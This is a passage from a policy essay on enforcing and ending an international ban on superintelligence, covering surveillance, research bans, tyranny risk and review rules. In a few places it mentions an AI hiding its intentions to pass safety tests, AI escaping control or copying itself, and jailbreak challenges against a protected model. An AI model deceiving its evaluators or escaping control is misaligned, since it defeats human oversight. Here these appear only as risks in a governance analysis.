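| Chipmakers and operators of large data centres | Two dozen advanced chip plants and up to about 1,300 large data centres | Production, power use, what the chips are doing | From the start | From the start |
| AI researchers | 5,000 to 70,000 | Jobs, publications, interviews | From the start | From the start |
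| Small businesses that could hide about 100 chips | Millions | Purchases, electricity, premises | After 3 years | After 36 years |
| Owners of ordinary computers | Over a billion | Programs running at home | After 8 or 9 years | After about 100 years |

Governments already watch some companies as closely as the first row requires. Two resident inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless an inspector is on site.

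The MIRI draft covers the first two rows and part of the third, since it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. It doesn't cover the last row. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting research mainly to avoid the need for such monitoring, which in effect means watching tens of thousands of specialists instead of a billion households.

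That would be a good trade if the research ban worked. To keep home computers out of the table for 50 years, governments would have to hold algorithmic progress below about 1.2-fold a year. The limit would have to be even lower in practice, because home computers improve too. If the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, then after about 26 to 45 years an ordinary computer could do the dangerous run in a year, even with no algorithmic progress. This is the best support for Matthew Barnett's "few decades". The MIRI draft restricts research on AI chips, and its notes suggest that governments might extend this to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. A ban meant to last a century would probably have to slow the improvement of ordinary computers as well.

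The number of people able to build a forbidden system matters because a single success could defeat the ban. If one in 100,000 of them tried each year, 70,000 capable researchers would make fewer than one attempt a year on average. If AI tools made a billion people capable, there would be 10,000 attempts a year, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss ten.

### What watching everybody would involve

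The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes in advance and at solving global problems together. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

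Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to use it whatever the punishment, so police would have to catch them while they were preparing. The equivalent for AI would be a dangerous system that people could train at home. A larger share of people would probably be willing to try, because it would also attract people who do not want to destroy anything. Many would expect to get rich, and some would believe their system was safe.

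In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world output. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. If the AI flagged one person in a thousand every day and each check took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle the alarms. Expense would therefore do little to prevent such a system.

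The tag would work poorly for enforcing an AI ban. It watches people's hands and the objects around them, which would help catch somebody assembling a bomb, but somebody writing a training program looks like anyone else at a desk. Enforcers would have to see what every computer was running, as well as the private messages and documents on it.

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He says he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments, and he lists dangers himself. Such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and people who thought everything they said was recorded might become bland and guarded. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his remedy, but its writer conceded in the comments to being careless in places about how far Bostrom endorses it.

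Bostrom also suggests narrower controls that would give partial protection. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, for instance, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. The MIRI draft would similarly let customers keep using large computing clusters at monitored sites. Controls like these spare the public from surveillance as long as dangerous work needs unusual equipment.

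### Whether a worldwide system could become a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about what would happen to the institutions that enforced such controls. In extracts from a book chapter, posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he asks why totalitarian states have been short-lived. Hitler's regime fell after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues that such a regime needs successors who believe in it. Future leaders who deal with freer countries tend to lose that belief, but a regime that isolates them falls behind its rivals.

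A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without putting itself at a disadvantage. Caplan therefore fears both movement towards world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

Enforcing an AI ban with worldwide inspections and penalties would be a step towards world government, although a small one if each country kept its own laws and leaders. But the ban would also block the technology most likely to solve a dictatorship's succession problem, because an advanced AI could pursue a dead ruler's goals indefinitely. By Caplan's reasoning, the most dangerous way to enforce a ban would be a worldwide AI guardian, because it would have no rival and need no successor.

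Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), along with his fear that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for world government. Spread evenly, 5 percent in a thousand years is about 0.5 percent a century. If a ban made a lasting tyranny ten times as likely, the risk would be about 5 percent a century, half of the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider reason enough for a ban. Caplan would reject the comparison, because in 2008 he was not convinced that AI threatened anyone's life more than air travel did. All these figures are guesses, so the comparison mainly shows that the dispute depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

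Others consider a lasting tyranny less likely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, points out that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which involves several unlikely steps. But a worldwide enforcement system could make it easier to gain that dominance, because whoever captured the system would have access to inspectors and records in every country.

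People also lose a form of protection when a rule applies everywhere. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. Even without a world government, an AI researcher who disagreed with a worldwide ban could not escape it by moving, though everybody else could still leave a country that abused its monitoring powers.

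### The case for a duller future

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Matthew Barnett in 2023 that he thought a successful ban would more likely lead to an ordinary future in which one industry stagnated and the rest of society carried on.

He asks readers to imagine telling somebody in 1978 that the United States would build almost no new nuclear power stations for 45 years. The listener might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, regulators kept tightening the rules until new stations became uneconomical. The Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 percent.

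Heninger gives other examples of technologies that existing institutions have held back. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Only one researcher, in China, is known to have produced genetically modified babies, and the authorities arrested him.

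Heninger gives two reasons why cheating may be less of a problem. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these centres, the work usually doesn't move to another country. It is also easier to stop people inventing something than to stop them copying it. DeepSeek's quick rise is only an apparent counterexample, because DeepSeek was catching up with a technology that others had already shown to work. Under a ban, it would have had no newer models to follow.

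He also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. An institution survives if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. A police state collapses when even the elite stop believing in it. This is his simplified account of how the Soviet Union ended. If he is right, a ban would gain more from public support than from surveillance.

Heninger notes that most of the precedents cover about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a century but not about a thousand years. Nuclear power is also an imperfect precedent, because power stations are enormous, easy to find and expensive to build, whereas a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. Heninger concedes this difference, as well as the money that AI might earn, but argues that politicians cannot tell AI's promises from the hype around other technologies. After three years in which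 Washington and Beijing have fought over AI chips, that argument is less convincing than it was in 2023. His case is strongest for the first decades of a ban, when violators would still need large data centres and few people would have to be watched.

### Which path concentrates power more

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it can be controlled, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Those people could gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and it might be impossible to take that power away from them.

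This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its builders could control it. It is less relevant to people who think superintelligence is distant, or that many companies would reach it at about the same time. The comparison also leaves out milder policies. Matthew Barnett favours compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for powerful systems. These would give governments less power than a ban, but they would leave companies free to build superintelligence, which MIRI considers the main danger.

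The MIRI draft would give the American and Chinese governments unusual power, since a small country would open its laboratories to their officials without having a vote on the rules. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, so governments could end up less closely watched than private companies.

Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several governments as safeguards. To protect researchers' secrets, they also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies, which may not pass on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. They note that this rule can keep the information even from oversight bodies. It would protect the people being monitored from leaks, but it would also make abuse harder to discover.

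### Privacy and limits built into the hardware

Verification by a chip lock such as flexHEG could reveal less than an ordinary inspection, because inspectors would not see the code or data. Aarne and Petrie stress that a chip's user would always know what the chip was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand, which they see as the difference between deliberate verification and surveillance. Under a ban, though, refusing might mean losing the use of the chips.

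Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a global regime for controlling computing would have significant potential for abuse. Besides requiring several states to approve any change to the rules, they suggest these protections:

- Governments would put the locks only in specialised AI chips, never in people's personal devices, and could write the limits on their use into national laws or constitutions.
- A licence from any one of a group of major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree before they could disable it.
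- A baseline ruleset would always let small clusters run any program.

Each protection would make a long ban easier to evade. If a chip needs only one signature to keep running, a single government can keep a violator's chips running. A permanent right to use small clusters is harmless only while they cannot train anything dangerous, and at threefold progress 16 H100s would be enough within five years. A promise to leave personal devices alone would run into the same problem a few years later. Drafters would have to decide in advance whether the right or the ban takes priority. Aarne and Petrie designed these protections for governing AI as it advances, a setting in which the leading developers would still need large numbers of specialised chips.

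The privacy technology also helps mainly with data centres, where chips can sign statements about the computations they have run. It can't verify what researchers have been thinking about, so inspectors have to ask them about their work, read it or talk to their colleagues.

### Forbidden topics

Research bans would burden researchers from the first day. The MIRI draft would stop them from publishing or teaching banned methods, and would have each government set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A student who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train a model would have to report it and keep quiet. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense.

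American law has precedents for parts of this. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography alone. Until 1996 it also treated encryption as a military item for export purposes, which held back private development of a technology that online banking and shopping now depend on. Restrictions that make sense to security officials can therefore delay something of great civilian value.

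Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that they might have to be fairly broad within it. The boundary would be hard to draw. For example, a method that made a medical imaging model much cheaper to train might do the same for a general one. The treaty might later restrict connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, which neuroscientists use to study how brains work. Researchers unsure of the rules would probably avoid topics near the boundary, so the loss would extend beyond the banned topics.

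Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear bombs shows how a research ban can undermine itself. If the American government closed every physics department to hide the secret, the expelled students and professors would speculate about the reason. Some would work out the secret, and one might publish it to impress colleagues or prove the ban useless. Scientists abroad would discover it anyway. An AI ban would have an advantage, because governments could explain the danger without revealing how to build anything. But it would put thousands of specialists out of work, and some would keep thinking about the problem.

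In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to restrict their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They prohibited a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and let most of the field continue under safety guidelines. Scientists are more likely to accept rules they write themselves. It would be harder for AI researchers to restrict their own work in this way, because many work for companies whose business depends on the research a ban would stop.

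Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That would need little policing, but it would affect universities much more than the leading AI companies, which already keep their newest methods secret. To reach those companies, inspectors would have to examine unpublished work.

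## The cost of a ban that is hard to revise

Surveillance and lost research would be justified if an AI ban prevented a catastrophe. But a ban can be a mistake, and a mechanism that stops a government from abandoning a good ban also stops it from abandoning a bad one. A ban could be wrong from the start because superintelligence was never as dangerous as the ban's supporters believed. It could also be right at first and become outdated, for example because researchers learn to control such systems while the law stays the same.

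If the ban were a mistake, that would be hard to notice, because while it works nobody builds a superintelligence and finds out whether it is safe. Patients would also not know which cures the ban had prevented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the harms of excessive precaution are often diffuse and delayed, which makes them easy to underrate next to more vivid ones.

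### What a mistaken ban would cost

The largest loss might be medical. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to roughly 3 billion over a fifty-year ban. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. Building it at once would then raise the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would be 33 percent.

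That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk of extinction. The best delay in years is (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]. Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1 in 40), and m₁ is the yearly death rate once superintelligence is built (1 in 1,400). The table applies the formula to nine cases.

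| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

In the model, a delay of decades is best only if the risk is very high and safety research is slow but not useless. MIRI's staff, who think extinction is likely, could accept the model and still want a long ban. But if the model is right, their argument that even a 10 percent risk justifies a long ban is wrong.

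However, the model counts only the interests of people alive now, so it treats extinction as eight billion early deaths. In a discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent". The result also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would deliver centuries of healthy life, which nobody can check in advance.

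Even among people alive now, the losses from a ban would be unequal. Old and sick people have the least time to wait, and poor people have less to lose from a gamble on AI. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country could accept decades of delay at little personal risk.

Medical progress without superintelligence would make a ban less harmful. In Bostrom's example, a treatment cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, and people could then wait 50 years for a safer system with a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. The MIRI draft lets its technical body authorise training runs above the limit for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, although either the United States or China can veto them. Such exemptions would reduce the harm from a mistaken ban, but they would also give companies a strong reason to describe other projects as medical.

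The economic loss could also be large, because AI able to do most human work might speed up growth a great deal. If, for illustration, incomes grew by 5 percent a year without a ban and 2 percent with one, incomes after fifty years would be about four times higher without the ban. Some of that gain would still come from models the ban allows, so the loss is the difference between what those models could achieve and what a superintelligence could.

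### The long-run future

Some philosophers also count the people who might live in the distant future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that a civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support at least 10^23 people. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means that more than ten trillion people who could have lived never will.

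Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a negligible share of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he thinks cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On this view a fifty-year mistake hardly matters, but a ban that never ends could be almost as bad as extinction. Suppose a ban removed a 10 percent risk of extinction but had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent ban deprived humanity of its whole long-run future, the ban would have no net benefit. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people might settle other planets without superintelligence, only more slowly. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that Yudkowsky and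 Soares seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, although their proposed treaty has no end date.

### Option value

Supporters of a ban can reply that governments could lift it later, but nobody can undo an extinction. This argument relies on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open while learning more. Economists apply the idea to investments that a firm cannot reverse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 model by Naudé and Gries that treats developing general AI as such an investment.

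Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100, a disaster is worth −1,000, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. Building now is then worth −10 on average, slightly worse than the 0 from never building. Suppose also that a ten-year ban would let researchers find out for certain whether superintelligence would be safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 80. Governments would lift the ban in the 90 percent of cases where superintelligence was safe, so the ban would be worth 72 on average.

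Almost all of that value depends on being able to lift the ban. If entrenchment left only a one in four chance of lifting it after good news, the ban would be worth 18. Lifting it carelessly also reduces its value. If governments could lift the ban freely but their tests wrongly passed one dangerous system in five, it would be worth 52. Entrenchment makes careless lifting less likely by making any lifting harder, so drafters have to decide whether they worry more about lifting the ban when they shouldn't or failing to lift it when they should.

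A ban also has no option value unless people learn something while it lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related problem, in which lessons from weaker models lose value as AI improves. In one case half the knowledge survives each unit of progress, so an eighth would survive three units. Waiting also has a downside in this model, because the earlier stages of development go ahead without the extra protection.

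Scher and colleagues reject a late pause because developers might pass the dangerous point without knowing it. Their approach is safer if the danger arrives without warning, but it leaves researchers studying models that may be unlike the ones they worry about. The exemption for safety evaluations could reduce this problem if both governments were willing to use it.

### How moratoria have ended

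Some moratoria on research have ended quickly. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists at the Asilomar meeting replaced the halt with safety guidelines in February 1975. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review process, though a later administration ordered a new pause in 2025.

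Some temporary bans have become permanent. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. None of them restarted. That summer parliament voted to close the remaining reactors by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The moratorium was only one cause. An earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002, Angela Merkel's government had postponed it only in 2010, and many voters already wanted it before the accident.

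The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. But two years later a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it remains in force.

The biologists had a date for a decision, wanted to resume their work, and could test the danger with small experiments. An AI ban would have few of these advantages. Companies would want to resume, but the ban would shrink them and weaken their lobbying to lift it, while the coalition that won the ban would only have to defend it. Safety would also be hard to demonstrate, because an AI that hid its intentions might pass every test. If the law required proof of safety, researchers might not be able to provide it for decades, or ever.

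Bostrom suggests that a pause could also drag on because the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will suit them. By then, new people will be in charge and will have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would be such a body.

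He also expects a ban's origin to affect how long it lasts. A ban that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that comes from a mass movement and makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Supporters of an AI ban therefore face a tradeoff, because the kind of movement that would keep the ban in force would also make it more likely to become permanent.

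### Would lifting a ban cause a sudden jump?

Ending a long ban might itself be dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while the law limited training, developers could use all the accumulated improvement as soon as the ban ended. AI researchers call this an overhang. If the computing power available to a developer grew 1.3-fold a year during a twenty-year ban and algorithms improved 1.1-fold a year, the developer could then train a model with about 1,300 times the effective compute available at the start, and society would have had no experience with the models in between.

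The fear could also keep a mistaken ban in place. Each year of delay would make the possible jump larger and give cautious legislators a better reason to delay again.

Evidence from other technologies suggests that progress rarely jumps after an interruption ends. A search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one case that resembled an overhang after an outside interruption. The land speed record stood still during the Second World War and rose little until 1963. Drivers then fitted cars with jet engines developed for aircraft, and the record rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to its earlier trend. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so the alcohol industry did not jump ahead either.

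Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the rules that followed Asilomar are an example. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and skilled people take years to replace. A ban would probably also slow the improvement of the chips AI uses, because AI is a main market for them.

The land speed record should worry supporters of a ban, though, because the engines kept improving for another purpose. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, so demand for AI chips could stay high even if nobody could train larger ones. The draft's limits on chip production and research would reduce the overhang, but they would also make the ban more harmful if it was a mistake.

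Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the training limit in steps. If they doubled it every six months, a 1,300-fold increase would take about five years, and they could stop if a new model alarmed them. Inspectors would have to enforce each new limit throughout. If the ban collapsed because a major country walked out, the whole overhang would be released at once.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

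None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies what would have to happen for the parties to declare success and end it. They mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke therefore proposes four tests for a relaxation condition, which he ranks in this order of importance. The condition should track the real danger accurately, even when companies try to game it; leave governments some control over their own decisions; let everyone verify whether the world has met it; and have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives his grades for accuracy, sovereignty and verifiability.

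| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

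Several of the easily verified conditions for ending a ban have flaws. Developers who expected a time limit to expire would prepare for that day and lobby hard as it approached. If the ban ended after several years without an AI incident, somebody who wanted it to continue could cause one on purpose, and the lack of incidents would be weak evidence that stronger systems are safe. If the ban could end only when a particular country joined a global project, that country could demand concessions from the others in return for joining.

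Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to define in treaty language. Finke considers a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with an expert council to judge the solutions. He also considers requiring a capable system that people cannot trick into producing harmful output, which would be hard to certify. One developer's paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

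Because nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to draft them in that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on cuts, but the AI agreement would impose limits from the start. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

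Under this design, a mistaken ban would be easy to end, but so would a justified one. A government that wanted to race could end the ban by refusing every proposal and every extension. The Antarctic mining ban instead continues by default until the parties agree on a replacement. Supporters of a long AI ban would want that default, and they could still adopt Finke's idea of an organisation that works out what would justify lifting the ban.

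Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending their agreement. Alignment researchers should have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and there should be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and development should happen in a single, globally monitored project. World leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the draft's rule on amendments includes none of these conditions, so the United States and China could lift the ban before any are met or keep it after all of them are.

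In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a statement that sets a shorter test. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans think developers should not build superintelligence until they can show it is safe and controllable, a result that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported. Only 5 percent favoured the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

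The statement gives no way to measure either condition. Scientists are far from a consensus now. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. If consensus meant that fewer than 5 percent of researchers held that view, a small minority of pessimists could keep the ban in force. Public support could also lag behind the evidence, because voters would have heard decades of warnings about the danger and have no experience of the benefits.

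### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Drafters often want a rule that a few officials can tighten quickly and only a large majority can loosen. Such a rule suits a threshold that becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and chip firmware could enforce it. But excessive cuts would accumulate because they are hard to reverse. If officials cut the limit by 20 percent too much ten times and nobody could reverse the cuts, the limit would end up at about a tenth of the right level.

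Making each cut temporary, as the MIRI draft does with emergency changes, avoids most of this problem. A trial period of, say, two years instead of the draft's thirty days would give officials time to gather evidence without making a bad guess permanent.

Finke hopes governments might eventually do without relaxation conditions by forbidding dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. Such a rule would not become stricter than its purpose required as safety improved. But a determined developer could game any existing test for those abilities, and banning an ability would still be a mistake if people learned to control it.

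### Reviewing a ban over fifty years

Regular reviews make it easier to end a mistaken ban, but they also raise the risk of lifting a justified one. Suppose governments review a ban every five years for fifty years, which gives nine reviews before the end. If the ban is a mistake and each review has an even chance of repealing it, it lasts about 10 years on average. If the ban is justified and each review has a 2 percent chance of lifting it, the chance of losing it within the fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent.

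| Time between reviews | Average life of a mistaken ban | Chance of wrongly losing a justified ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 38% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 19 years | 8% |
| 25 years | 38 years | 2% |
| No reviews | 50 years | 0% |

The right interval between reviews depends on how bad it would be to lose a justified ban. Moving from ten-year to five-year reviews shortens a mistaken ban by about 9 years and raises the risk of losing a justified one by about 9 percentage points. If the ban is equally likely to be mistaken or justified, the shorter interval is better only when losing a justified ban is less than about 100 times as bad as one needless year of prohibition. Someone who expects the loss of the ban to lead to extinction would therefore choose longer intervals than someone who expects it to lead to a manageable accident.

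An even chance of repeal at each review is optimistic for an entrenched ban. If the chance were 10 percent, a mistaken ban would last about 33 years on average and have a 39 percent chance of lasting the full fifty years.

Making reviews more accurate helps more than making them rarer. Suppose a vote to lift the ban took effect only if a separate body, with different experts, agreed a year later. If each body erred as often as the single body did, but independently of the other, the chance of losing a justified ban would fall from 17 percent to about 0.4 percent. A mistaken ban would last about 20 years. With reviews by one body every ten years, it would last almost as long, and the chance of losing a justified ban would be 8 percent. Experts read the same papers and would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Governments could increase it by choosing the second body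 from people who had argued for lifting the ban when the first was cautious, and for keeping it when the first was eager to lift it.
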